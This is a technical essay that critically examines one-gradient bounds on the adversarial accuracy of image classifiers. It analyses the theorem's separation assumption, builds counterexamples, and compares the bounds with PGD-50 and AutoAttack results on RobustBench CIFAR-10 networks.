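The formula comes from Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020). In *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, they studied how much the optimal value of an optimization problem changes if the probability distribution it depends on is slightly wrong. Their applications range from option pricing to regression, and they already proposed the gradient term as a measure of a neural network's sensitivity to adversarial examples. Bai and colleagues added the step from loss to accuracy.

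The theorem of Bartl and colleagues covers finite orders above 1 and strictly convex gradient norms, and the sum of absolute values is not strictly convex. The theorem therefore excludes the most common case in image classification, an $\ell_\infty$ budget for every image. Bai and colleagues appeal to the theorem's proof as well as its statement, but a direct argument is enough for a finite test set. Near $x_i$ the loss is approximately $\mathcal{L}_i+g_i\cdot\delta$, where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss at $x_i$. As with the linear classifier, the worst perturbation in an $\ell_\infty$ ball raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g_i\|_1$. Averaging this increase over the images gives $\varepsilon G$. The argument requires only that the loss have a gradient at each test image. For a ReLU network, the gradient is missing only at points where a unit switches on or off.

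Bartl and colleagues assume that no probability lies on the edge of the input space, but a photograph with a fully black or white pixel lies on that edge. If making a black pixel darker would raise the loss, $G$ counts an increase that the adversary cannot obtain. The predicted loss is then too high, and the lower bound is looser than necessary. Leaving such pixels out of the sum corrects this.

The expansion also gives the best first-order attack, which moves each image in the direction that increases its loss fastest, by a distance proportional to $\|g_i\|_*^{\,q-1}$. At $p=2$, images with larger gradients move further. At $p=\infty$, the exponent is zero, so every image moves by the full budget and the attack is FGSM, the third step of the procedure.

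The two lower-bound formulas differ only in how they estimate $V(\varepsilon)$. The first uses the straight line $V(0)+\varepsilon G$, and the second uses $V_1$, the loss after the FGSM step. These estimates agree to first order but can differ at practical budgets. Because the perturbed images are within the adversary's reach, $V_1$ can never exceed $V(\varepsilon)$, so the second formula can only overstate the value that the exact worst-case loss would give. The straight line can err in either direction. Taking the smaller result is sensible, but both formulas underestimate $V(\varepsilon)$ if the loss curves upwards, which can happen at commonly used budgets.

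### The upper bound

The upper bound holds without any assumption because FGSM stays within the perturbation budget. Bai and colleagues count every image that the network classifies correctly after the FGSM step, including any it misclassified before. Those images don't count towards adversarial accuracy, so counting only images classified correctly both before and after the step gives a bound that is at least as tight, without extra computation.

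A large gap between $A_1$ and $A(\varepsilon)$ can arise for two reasons. First, a single step ignores the curvature of the loss surface. Second, when there are more than two classes, the perturbation that raises the loss most might not change the predicted class. Le and colleagues cite a proof that perfectly maximizing the cross-entropy loss can still lead to a correctly classified point when the ball contains a misclassified one.

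### Deriving the lower bound

Let $C$ be the mean loss on correctly classified images. The mean loss over all images is a weighted average,

$$V(0)=A(0)\,C+(1-A(0))\,W,$$

and rearranging it gives $W-V(0)=A(0)\,(W-C)$. The argument then treats a misclassification as something with a price. If turning a correct image into a misclassified one raises its loss by $W-C$, and the adversary can raise the mean loss by only $V(\varepsilon)-V(0)$, then the share of images lost is at most

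$$A(0)-A(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-C}.$$

Dividing by $A(0)$ and using the rearranged average gives the bound on the ratio:

$$\frac{A(\varepsilon)}{A(0)}\;\ge\;1-\frac{V(\varepsilon)-V(0)}{W-V(0)}=\frac{W-V(\varepsilon)}{W-V(0)}.$$

In the worked example, flipping an image requires a loss increase of 1.8 and the mean loss can rise by 0.188, so the adversary can flip at most 10.5% of the images.

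The proof has to justify that price. Bai and colleagues define $C(\varepsilon)$ as the highest mean loss that an attack can cause on the images that are correct after the attack, and $W(\varepsilon)$ as the highest mean loss it can cause on those that are wrong after it. Their central step is the inequality

$$V(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;A(\varepsilon)\,C(\varepsilon)+(1-A(\varepsilon))\,W(\varepsilon)+o(\varepsilon).$$

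Subtracting $V(0)$ from both sides and collecting terms gives

$$V(\varepsilon)-V(0)\;\ge\;(1-A(\varepsilon))\,(W(\varepsilon)-W)+A(\varepsilon)\,(C(\varepsilon)-C)+(W-C)\,(A(0)-A(\varepsilon))+o(\varepsilon).$$

The adversary can always leave the images unchanged, so $W(\varepsilon)\ge W$ and $C(\varepsilon)\ge C$. The first two terms on the right are therefore nonnegative, and dropping them gives the price inequality, up to an error smaller than first order. The last division also requires $W>C$, which means that the network's mean loss is higher on its mistakes than on its successes.

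The central step requires a single attack to reach, at least to first order, the lowest accuracy, the highest loss on correctly classified images and the highest loss on misclassified ones. Different attacks may achieve these separately, so the proof builds a composite distribution that takes its correctly classified part from one attack, its misclassified part from another and the proportions from a third. This composite may lie outside the budget, and Bai and colleagues introduce an assumption to keep it inside. The reverse inequality holds without the assumption, but the lower bound uses only the inequality that relies on it.

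### The separation assumption fails on real data

The assumption has two parts. The first requires every allowed attack to leave some images correct and some misclassified. This excludes a perfect classifier, for which $W$ would not exist. The second concerns how far an attack can move the correct images and the misclassified images as two separate groups. Let $P$ be the original distribution, $Q$ any distribution within the budget, $S$ the set of correctly classified labelled images and $S^c$ the rest. The requirement is

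$$\mathcal{W}_p\big(Q(\cdot|S),P(\cdot|S)\big)+\mathcal{W}_p\big(Q(\cdot|S^c),P(\cdot|S^c)\big)=o(\varepsilon),$$

where $\mathcal{W}_p$ is the Wasserstein distance. After any allowed attack, in other words, the group of correct images must lie much closer than $\varepsilon$ to the original correct images, and similarly for the misclassified ones. Bai and colleagues read this as saying that the classes are well separated, so that an attack with a small enough budget can rarely succeed.

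The formula requires much more than that. An attack could add the same vector $v$ of norm $\varepsilon$ to every image, with $\varepsilon$ too small to change any prediction. Each group would then contain the same images as before, each shifted by $v$. The Wasserstein distance between a distribution and a shifted copy of itself is the length of the shift, because the mean moves that far and the average distance moved under any transport plan is at least the distance between the means. The left-hand side is therefore $2\varepsilon$, which is not negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ however small $\varepsilon$ is, so the assumption fails even though the attack changes no prediction.

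Clipping pixels to the valid range doesn't fix this. If black or white pixels in some images rule out a common shift, the adversary can move each image by $\varepsilon$ in a direction that stays within the range. When $\varepsilon$ is less than half the smallest distance between two test images, each moved image is still nearest to its own original, and the groups have again moved by $\varepsilon$.

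The condition also fails for a continuous population of images with some right at the decision boundary. There, a shift can also change the proportions of the two groups, which moves the overall mean along the line joining the two group means. If neither group's mean moved to first order, the overall mean could move only along that line. But the adversary can shift every image in some other direction, and the overall mean then moves in that direction too. So the assumption is false wherever the images have two or more pixels and room to move, and the published theorem does not establish the lower bound for any ordinary image classifier.

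The assumption is also too strong, because it would make the lower bound equal the accuracy ratio to first order. If neither group could move to first order, the mean loss within each group couldn't rise to first order either, since the proof assumes the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant. The two terms that the derivation drops would then vanish, leaving only an error smaller than first order. In a real network, most of the early rise in loss comes from images whose predictions become less confident without changing class, which the assumption rules out.

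### A case in which the lower bound is badly wrong

Since the theorem doesn't guarantee the bound, the bound can fail. Suppose a network classifies 100 images into two classes and gets 90 right, each with a loss of 0.6, and 10 wrong, each with a loss of 2.0. With cross-entropy loss, a correct prediction flips when the probability of the correct class falls below one half, which happens when the loss exceeds $\log 2\approx0.693$. An attack that raises every loss by 0.1 brings the loss on the 90 correct images to 0.7 and flips them all, so adversarial accuracy is zero while clean accuracy is 90%.

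The formula assumes that each flipped image adds $2.0-0.6=1.4$ to the total loss. With a rise of 0.1 in the mean loss, it allows accuracy to drop by $0.1/1.4$, or about 7 points, and puts adversarial accuracy at no less than 82.9%. Flipping an image actually added only 0.1 to its loss, because all the correct images were close to the boundary. The central step of the proof fails here because the highest loss on mistakes and the lowest accuracy come from different attacks. $W(\varepsilon)$ is at least 2.1, because the adversary can raise the mean loss on the ten original mistakes to that value without flipping any image. Once the other 90 images are also misclassified, each at a loss of 0.7, the mean loss on misclassified images is only 0.84.

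The same thing happens with a linear classifier, so curvature isn't the cause. The loss there is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the margin, and the attack lowers every margin by the same amount. Flipping the 90 images requires lowering the margin by about 0.2. The straight-line formula then allows a drop of 7.4 points, and the exact worst-case loss allows 7.7.

A smaller budget does not necessarily help either. On a finite test set with no image exactly on the boundary, a small enough budget changes no predictions, so the accuracy ratio is exactly 1 and the lower bound holds trivially. For a large population, suppose that 90% of images are classified correctly, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, and that the remaining 10% still have a loss of 2.0. Let the classifier be linear, with weights whose absolute values sum to 1, so that a budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers each margin by $\varepsilon$.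 At a budget of 0.01, one in twenty of the correct images becomes misclassified and accuracy falls by 4.5 points, but the formula allows a fall of only 0.38 points. At a budget of 0.001, accuracy falls by 0.45 points and the formula allows 0.038. The formula understates the damage about twelvefold at every small budget, so the bound fails even asymptotically as the budget approaches zero.

The lower bound also depends, oddly, on the images that the network already gets wrong. They have no bearing on how many correct images an adversary can flip, yet their loss determines how large a drop in accuracy the bound allows for a given rise in loss. If the ten mistakes in the first example had a loss of 10 instead of 2.0, the same rise of 0.1 would allow a drop of only 1.1 points, although all 90 correct images would still flip. A network can thus get a better lower bound by being more confident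 in its mistakes. $W$ is also noisy for an accurate network, since it is computed from few images (20 out of 1,000 if the network is 98% accurate).

Le and colleagues prove a general result that supports this. Worst-case loss ranks classifiers in the same order as adversarial accuracy, for all data sets, budgets and classifiers, only if the loss takes one fixed value on correct predictions and a higher fixed value on wrong ones, apart from an offset that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition. For example, a two-class classifier that is right by a margin of 0.01 everywhere in every ball has perfect adversarial accuracy and a worst-case loss of 0.688. Another that is wrong by 0.01 on 95% of images at their worst points, and right with near certainty on the rest, has an adversarial accuracy of 5% but a lower worst-case loss of 0.663.

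Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under their attacks had the higher classification error. Their proof covers all possible scoring functions, so it didn't establish that this happens among trained networks. The finding doesn't refute the formula of Bai and colleagues, which also uses $W$ and $V(0)$, but it shows that worst-case loss alone is an unreliable guide to adversarial accuracy.

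### Why the formula can still come close

The argument that flipping an image takes a loss increase of $W-C$ contains two errors with opposite effects. Images near the decision boundary flip with a much smaller increase, which makes the bound too high. The formula also attributes the whole rise in mean loss to flipped images. This makes the bound too low, because much of the rise comes from images that keep their class or were already misclassified.

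In the first worked example, suppose that the attack flips 9% of the images and raises the loss of each by 0.6, a third of the rise the formula assumes for a flip. These flips account for 0.054 of the total rise of 0.188, and the other images account for the remaining 0.134. The formula allows a drop of 10.5 points against a true drop of 9, so the bound holds. It is fairly tight because two errors nearly cancel. The formula assumes too large a rise per flip, but it also attributes the whole rise in loss to flips. The bound fails when many correct images are close to the boundary and the loss on the other images rises slowly. Whether this happens in trained networks is an empirical question, so the case for the method rests on tests with published networks from RobustBench.

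Computing both bounds can expose some failures, because a lower bound that exceeds the upper bound must be wrong. In the two-class linear example, FGSM flips every correct image, so the upper bound is zero, while the lower bound is above 0.9. The lower bound can also be wrong without exceeding the upper bound, because FGSM may have missed adversarial examples.

The individual gradients also contain more information than their average. A loss below $\log 2$ means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, which guarantees a correct prediction with any number of classes. One can therefore count the images for which $\mathcal{L}_i+\varepsilon\|g_i\|_1$ stays below $\log 2$. This test still relies on a first-order estimate, and with many classes it may reject robust images, but it does not depend on $W$ or on an average over images. In the two-class linear example, it correctly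 rejects all 90 images.

### Claims about new images

Beyond the test set in hand, Bai and colleagues also use the lower bound to derive guarantees for images the network has not yet seen. The training and test sets are both samples from one population, so each lies within some Wasserstein distance of it, and one can treat that distance as an adversary's budget.

Because images have so many pixels, the bound on the expected distance between sample and population shrinks very slowly as samples are added. With $N$ samples and $n$ input values per image, it is proportional to $N^{-1/n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the training set has 50,000 images, so this factor is $50{,}000^{-1/3072}\approx0.996$. The full training set therefore reduces the bound by less than half a percent compared with a single image. Bai and colleagues note that other work obtains estimates without this dependence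 on dimension under further conditions. Their own guarantees also depend on the separation assumption wherever they use the lower bound, so for practical purposes the one-gradient figures describe only the images used to compute them.

### Training with the same expansion

The expansion of the worst-case loss does not depend on the separation assumption, and the same four researchers have since used it to build a training method. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) start from TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for how much an attack can change the network's predictions. They replace the penalty's per-image attack with a 20-step attack whose budget limits the root mean square.

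Sharing a budget among images is difficult during training, because the right share for one image depends on the gradients of all the others, which change after every update. For each batch, the method estimates the gradient term $G$ of the whole training set from a random tenth of it. It then gives the batch a budget of $\varepsilon\,G_B/G$, where $G_B$ is the gradient term of that batch alone. If the network's weights stayed fixed, attacks within these batch budgets would together form an allowed attack on the whole set. Across five networks, estimates of $G$ from a tenth of the data were closer to the full value for the more robust networks. Anyone computing the one-gradient bounds on a large data set could save time in the same way, but would introduce some sampling error.

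The researchers applied the method to five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, using up to 20 further passes through the original CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

| Earlier training | Clean | Per-image attack | Root-mean-square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, TRADES | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
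| Original images, data filtering | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Additional real images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images, first network | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| 20 million synthetic images, second network | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

All five networks gained 1 to 10 points of accuracy against the root-mean-square attack and lost some clean accuracy. The paper's summary describes per-image robustness as maintained, but it rose in the two networks trained on the original images alone and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points in the other three. The evaluation used 20-step attacks, including one of the same kind as in training, so the gains might be smaller against a stronger or different attack.

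## How fast and how tight the one-gradient bounds are on published networks

The theorem behind the lower bound does not cover ordinary image classifiers, so support for using the bound on them has to come from experiments. Bai and colleagues computed both bounds for robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and compared them with the accuracy ratio under a multi-step attack. They report testing 60 networks for $\ell_\infty$ and 20 for $\ell_2$, though their tables list 61 and 19. The conference version adds CIFAR-100 and a RobustBench selection of 5,000 ImageNet images.

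RobustBench publishes AutoAttack results at only one budget per norm, 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1/2 for $\ell_2$. Running AutoAttack at the smaller budgets (2/255 and 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 1/8 and 1/4 for $\ell_2$) would have taken too much compute, so the reference at those budgets is PGD-50, run with both the cross-entropy and the DLR loss.

### Speed

The table gives the average time in seconds per batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In WideResNet names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

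| Network type | AutoAttack | Both bounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 175 | 0.49 | 357 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 197 | 0.52 | 379 |
| ResNet-50 | 271 | 0.17 | 1,594 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 401 | 0.55 | 729 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 456 | 0.53 | 860 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,369 | 1.46 | 1,623 |

At these rates, AutoAttack would take almost 66 hours to process the 10,000 test images on the largest type of network, and the bounds would take about two and a half minutes. On a ResNet-18, AutoAttack would take just under five hours and the bounds 49 seconds.

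The speed-up estimated by counting passes is somewhat larger than any of the measured ones. On average, 57.66% of images survive AutoAttack on these networks. At up to 9,700 passes per survivor, AutoAttack needs about 5,600 passes per image, nearly 1,900 times the three that the bounds need. The measured speed-ups are probably lower because fixed overheads take up much of such a short calculation. The bounds took a third as long on ResNet-50 as on ResNet-18, although ResNet-50 is the larger network, so times under a second are a poor guide to the arithmetic involved. The speed-up should grow at smaller budgets, because more images survive and AutoAttack needs more passes.

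The speed advantage is much smaller against PGD-50. Bai and colleagues report that their 50-step attacks took between 1 and 12 hours per run on one GPU and that the bounds were about 50 times faster, as one would expect from replacing fifty gradients with one. Counting every pass gives a factor of 33 against a single PGD-50 run and 67 against the two runs, one per loss, that make up the reference. PGD that stops early would narrow the gap further.

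The amount of computation depends mainly on the network. Wasserstein distances usually take a lot of computation for high-dimensional inputs, but the formulas need only the loss gradient. Bai and colleagues argue that image size therefore affects only the first layer and the number of classes only the last. This is true if the hidden layers have a fixed size. In a convolutional network, a larger image also means more computation in the later layers, unless the network shrinks the image early, as most ImageNet networks do. Timings by Le and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect. Auto-PGD took 5 minutes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on one ResNet-18 and 7 minutes for 5,000 ImageNet images on another. That is about three times as long per image, although an ImageNet image of the usual size has 49 times as many pixels.

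### Two networks compared

RobustBench labels each network with an author, a year and a word from the title of the paper that introduced it. Carmon2019Unlabeled has a clean accuracy of 89.69%. At 2/255, Bai and colleagues found an accuracy ratio of 0.9431 under PGD-50, with the upper bound 0.0056 above it and the lower bound 0.0122 below. The bounds correspond to accuracies of 85.1% and 83.5%, and the PGD-50 ratio to 84.59%. The table compares this network, in percentages, with Gowal2020Uncovering_28_10_extra, which has nearly the same clean accuracy.

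| Budget | Figure | Carmon2019 | Gowal2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean accuracy | 89.69 | 89.48 |
| 2/255 | Lower bound | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| 2/255 | PGD-50 | 84.59 | 84.78 |
| 2/255 | Upper bound | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| 4/255 | Lower bound | 76.6 | 76.9 |
| 4/255 | PGD-50 | 77.87 | 78.77 |
| 4/255 | Upper bound | 80.0 | 80.7 |

A range of 76.6% to 80.0% may well be enough for someone who needs to know that Carmon2019Unlabeled keeps roughly 78% accuracy at 4/255. The bounds can't show which of the two networks is more robust, because their ranges overlap almost completely. The networks' reference accuracies differ by 0.2 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points at 4/255, while the ranges at 4/255 are more than three points wide. Sixteen of the other 60 networks have a reference accuracy inside the range for Carmon2019Unlabeled.

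Ranking networks by one bound alone is also risky. Both bounds order this pair correctly at 4/255, but each reverses PGD-50's order for another pair. FGSM, which supplies the upper bound, gives 78.6% for Wang2020Improving and 78.2% for Dai2021Parameterizing, whereas PGD-50 gives 75.5% and 77.0%. The lower bound puts Sridhar2021Robust_34_15 a point ahead of Dai2021Parameterizing, while PGD-50 puts it 1.3 points behind.

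### The gaps across all networks

The next table summarizes the published results for every CIFAR-10 network. Each entry is the median gap between a bound and the reference, in percentage points of the accuracy ratio, with the smallest and largest gaps in brackets. The last four rows are for the Wasserstein threat model of order 2, in which the budget limits only the root mean square of the perturbations.

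| Adversary | Budget | Upper bound above reference | Lower bound below reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per image, $\ell_\infty$ | 2/255 | 0.73 (0.41 to 1.87) | 1.73 (0.65 to 3.49) |
| Per image, $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 2.25 (1.17 to 4.30) | 3.03 (0.89 to 6.11) |
| Per image, $\ell_2$ | 1/8 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.35) | 1.21 (0.63 to 1.78) |
| Per image, $\ell_2$ | 1/4 | 0.60 (0.29 to 1.15) | 2.35 (1.47 to 4.34) |
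| Order 2, $\ell_\infty$ | 1/510 | 0.88 (0.35 to 2.08) | 8.03 (1.34 to 13.11) |
| Order 2, $\ell_\infty$ | 1/255 | 1.89 (0.68 to 3.86) | 11.66 (1.85 to 19.88) |
| Order 2, $\ell_2$ | 1/32 | 0.36 (0.18 to 0.87) | 5.74 (3.58 to 8.55) |
| Order 2, $\ell_2$ | 1/16 | 0.85 (0.39 to 1.48) | 9.12 (5.05 to 12.67) |

Against per-image attacks at these budgets, no lower bound exceeded the reference in any of the 160 comparisons. That is a good record, given how easily the formula can fail in constructed examples. Evidently, the formula's two opposing errors nearly cancelled on networks like these.

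The median gap between the lower and upper bounds is 2.5 points at 2/255 and 5.2 points at 4/255. Whether that is tight enough depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. The networks' reference ratios at 4/255 run only from 0.806 to 0.910, so the median gap is half of the whole spread.

At 4/255, the midpoint of the two bounds is more accurate than either bound alone. It lies within one point of the reference ratio for 54 of the 61 networks, and the largest error is 1.7 points. At 2/255 the largest error is 1.2 points, and the midpoint is nearly always too low. No theorem supports the midpoint, so it is only an estimate, but it is probably the best way to get a rough figure from the two bounds at these budgets.

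For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Bai and colleagues published plots but no table of gaps. They report that the bounds closely enclose the reference for per-image attacks at 2/255 and 4/255, and that under the order-2 model their tightness varies by network.

### Why the lower bound looks so loose at order 2

At order 2 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, the lower bound is more than five points below the reference for 57 of the 61 networks. Some of this comes from the loss function. Bai and colleagues use cross-entropy for per-image attacks, but for order 2 they use their version of the DLR loss that is zero on misclassified images. This makes $W$ zero, and the bound reduces to

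$$\frac{W-V(\varepsilon)}{W-V(0)}=\frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V(0)}.$$

On correctly classified images, the DLR loss is the negative of the scaled margin, so the lower bound is the fraction of the average scaled margin that remains after the attack. If an attack reduces every scaled margin by 10% without causing any misclassifications, the bound falls to 0.9 even though the accuracy ratio is still 1.

The reference is also unreliable, because the order-2 attack that produced it is weak. Bai and colleagues report in their appendix that the Carlini-Wagner attack, a minimum-norm attack, succeeded on all 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images they tested, with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.000711. Given the same budget, their 50-step order-2 attack succeeded on 934, leaving 6.6% of the images correctly classified when the true figure was zero. It took 50 minutes, compared with four and a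 half hours for Carlini-Wagner on an older GPU.

Le and colleagues found a larger error at a larger budget. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255, they measured 46.71% accuracy under the same order-2 attack, close to the 46.58% that Bai and colleagues reported for that network. When they instead searched for the nearest misclassified point to each image and used the budget on the images that needed the smallest changes, accuracy fell to 25.19%.

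They did not repeat this at the small budgets used to test the bounds, but the published per-image results are enough for a check. PGD-50 reduces the accuracy of Carmon2019Unlabeled from 89.69% to 84.59% at 2/255 and to 77.87% at 4/255. So 5.10% of images flip under a perturbation of at most 2/255, and at least another 6.72% under one of at most 4/255. An order-2 adversary with a budget of 1/255 can use those perturbations on some images and leave the rest unchanged, provided that the mean squared perturbation, in units of 1/255, is at most 1. Flipping the first group uses $0.051\times 2^2=0.204$ of this. The remaining 0.796 is enough to flip $0.796/4^2$, or just under 5% of images, from the second group. Accuracy is then at most 79.6%, while the published order-2 reference for this network is 86.0%.

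The reference is thus at least six points too high. The lower bound for this network, 75.5%, is at most about four points below the true value, so most of the apparent gap of more than ten points comes from the weak attack.

For other networks, the same calculation shows that the lower bound is wrong. Wang2020Improving has the smallest published gap at this budget, with a lower bound of 82.0% against a reference of 83.6%. But its per-image results of 87.51%, 82.15% and 75.47% imply that an order-2 adversary can reduce accuracy to 77.2% or less, nearly five points below the lower bound. The bound also fails for Zhang2020Attacks, Pang2020Boosting, Chen2020Adversarial and Sehwag2021Proxy_ResNest152. Together with Wang2020Improving, these are the five networks whose lower bounds look tightest in the published table.

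A smaller budget would not rescue the order-2 bound. Suppose that correct images lie next to the decision boundary with density $\rho$, meaning that a share $\rho D$ of all images can be flipped by a perturbation of size $D$ or less. Flipping all of these costs a mean square of $\rho D^3/3$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2$ gives the share of images that the adversary can flip:

$$\rho D=(3\rho^2\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}.$$

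Halving the budget reduces this share by only 37%, but it halves the drop in accuracy that a straight-line formula allows. At small enough budgets, the formula therefore allows too small a drop. This means the order-2 lower bound is not even asymptotically correct for a large population with any images near the boundary.

### Limits of the per-image test

PGD-50, the reference for per-image attacks, also gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, so a lower bound below it may still be too high. This matters most where the gap is small. At 4/255, the lower bounds for Sridhar2021Robust_34_15, Huang2021Exploring and Huang2021Exploring_ema are each less than one percentage point below PGD-50 accuracy, so an attack that broke one more image in every hundred would show that all three are too high.

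PGD-50 could be off by that much. On the ResNet-18 at 8/255, Le and colleagues found that Auto-PGD left accuracy at 58.4% with cross-entropy and 57.6% with DLR, while AutoAttack reduced it to 55.5%. The error should be smaller at 4/255, where fewer images can be attacked successfully. If PGD-50 overestimated accuracy at 4/255 by two points on every network, about four fifths of the lower bounds would still hold.

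The choice of networks also favours the method. Bai and colleagues left out four networks: the two standard ones, one for each norm, because they resist no attack; one built around a differential equation; and the $\ell_\infty$ version of Ding2020MMA, because its accuracy under PGD was far from its accuracy under AutoAttack. The last omission is understandable, since PGD-50 would have been a useless reference for that network. But a large disagreement between the two attacks suggests that gradients may be misleading, and bounds computed from a gradient are most likely to fail on such networks. The $\ell_2$ version of Ding2020MMA stayed in the test, and its lower bound has the largest gap of the 19 networks at a budget of 1/4.

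With the standard networks excluded, almost all the evidence comes from networks trained to resist attacks. Several of those training methods smooth the loss surface, which makes any linear approximation more accurate. These results don't support using the lower bound on an undefended network or on one with an untested defence.

Bai and colleagues call their results "overwhelming evidence" that the theory is valid and relevant at the budgets they consider. The evidence is good for per-image attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at up to 4/255, but it relies on one kind of reference attack, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of the bounds. Le and colleagues tested the attack but not the bounds, and their results at order 2 count against the reference attack used to support the claim.

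## Checking that the linear approximation holds

The one-gradient lower bound is false for some networks at 8/255, the budget RobustBench uses to rank $\ell_\infty$ networks on CIFAR-10. Bai and colleagues plotted the bound against the accuracy ratio under AutoAttack, and for some networks the bound exceeds the ratio.

The published results for a budget of 8/255 are only a plot, but the tables for smaller budgets show how badly the straight-line formula, one of the two lower-bound formulas, fails at 8/255. This formula extends the loss along its initial gradient, so it predicts a drop in the accuracy ratio that is proportional to the budget. For Carmon2019Unlabeled, the published lower bound at 2/255 corresponds to a drop of 6.9 points in that ratio. The published bound is the lower of the two formulas' results, so the straight-line formula predicts a drop of at most 6.9 points. At 8/255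 it therefore predicts a drop of at most 27.6 points, which puts adversarial accuracy at 64.9% or higher. AutoAttack reduces this network's accuracy to 59.5%. The same calculation shows that the straight-line formula fails at 8/255 for at least 48 of the 61 networks, by nearly eight points in the worst case.

The other formula, which uses the measured loss after the FGSM step, does better. On all 61 networks, the drop allowed by the published bound more than doubles between 2/255 and 4/255. A straight line cannot produce that, so the published figure at 4/255 must come from the FGSM loss, and the loss must already have risen faster than the gradient predicts. This correction probably explains why the combined bound fails at 8/255 for only some networks, but it isn't always enough. For Carmon2019Unlabeled, fitting a quadratic to the two published drops gives roughly 60.6% at 8/255, still about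 a point too high.

### Which way the loss curves

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ again be the highest mean loss that an adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can cause. Adding a curvature term $\kappa$ to the straight line gives

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx V(0)+\varepsilon G+\tfrac12\kappa\varepsilon^2 .$$

The straight-line formula leaves out the last term, so its result for the accuracy ratio differs from the one with the true worst-case loss by

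$$\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon^2}{2\,(W-V(0))}.$$

The linear estimate of adversarial accuracy is too high if $\kappa$ is positive, because the loss then curves upwards, and lower than it needs to be if $\kappa$ is negative. The error quadruples when the perturbation budget doubles, so a method that works at 4/255 can fail at 8/255.

The earlier worked example had a clean accuracy of 90%, $V(0)=0.38$, $W=2.0$ and $G=12$. The table gives the resulting lower bound on adversarial accuracy with no curvature and with $\kappa=\pm200$.

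| Budget | Straight line | Loss curves upwards | Loss curves downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 79.5% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| 8/255 | 69.1% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Cross-entropy tends to curve upwards even when the network is linear. For a two-class linear classifier, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the margin. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 and rises by only 0.119 per unit of lost margin. Under the linear approximation, an attack that removes the whole margin would raise the loss to 0.365, but the actual loss at the boundary is 0.693. Images that the network classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient term, although their loss can rise steeply farther from the original image.

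The modified DLR loss that Bai and colleagues use for the order-2 threat model rises more and more slowly in their experiments, because an image stops adding to the increase once it is misclassified.

### Repeating the calculation with more steps

Bai and colleagues have no theorem that says how large a budget can be before the approximation breaks down. They offer a rule of thumb instead:

1. Compute the one-gradient lower bound.
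2. Run PGD for five steps at the same budget, record the mean loss $V_5$ and compute $(W-V_5)/(W-V(0))$.
3. If the two results are close, keep the one-gradient bound. If they differ significantly, use the five-step result.
4. After a significant difference, consider repeating the calculation with ten steps and comparing again.

They set no threshold for "close". The five-step result takes about five times as much computation as the one-gradient bound and a tenth as much as PGD-50. In their code the step size depends on the number of steps, so a ten-step run has to start again from the original images. Completing all four stages takes about 16 gradients per image, roughly a third of the work of PGD-50.

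This brings back the multi-step attack that the bound was meant to replace. A five-step run also records how many images the network still classifies correctly, which is a valid upper bound on adversarial accuracy and may already be close to what a longer attack would find. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 4/255 before and after fine-tuning it on adversarial examples:

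| Attack | Ordinary training | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Adversarial accuracy under a seven-step attack was within 0.3 points of accuracy under a twenty-step attack on both networks. If five or ten steps do nearly as well as a longer attack, the accuracy under that short attack is more useful than a lower bound computed from its loss, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about the loss. The table also shows that the one-gradient method depends heavily on adversarial training. FGSM, which supplies the one-gradient upper bound, overstates adversarial accuracy by at least 4.1 points on the fine-tuned network and by at least 37.8 points on the ordinary one.

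The check also tests only whether one step achieves most of the possible rise in loss, not whether changing an image's predicted class requires a large rise. In the earlier two-class linear example, five steps would give almost the same result as one, so the check would pass a bound that is badly wrong.

When the loss curves downwards, the five-step result is higher than the one-gradient bound because it doesn't use the straight-line formula. This makes the bound less accurate for networks such as Wang2020Improving, whose one-gradient bound was already too high. Bai and colleagues treat the increase as an improvement, and their plots for the order-2 model show the bound moving towards the reference, but that reference is also too high because the order-2 attack is weak.

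### A linearised network under attack

The mean loss can hide large errors on individual images. Pal and Vidal (2020) measured some of these errors directly in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. They trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each test image, they also built a linear model that matched the network's score and gradient at that image, then classified the same perturbed images with both models. The one-step attack is the $\ell_2$ version of FGSM, which moves the image along the gradient by the full budget.

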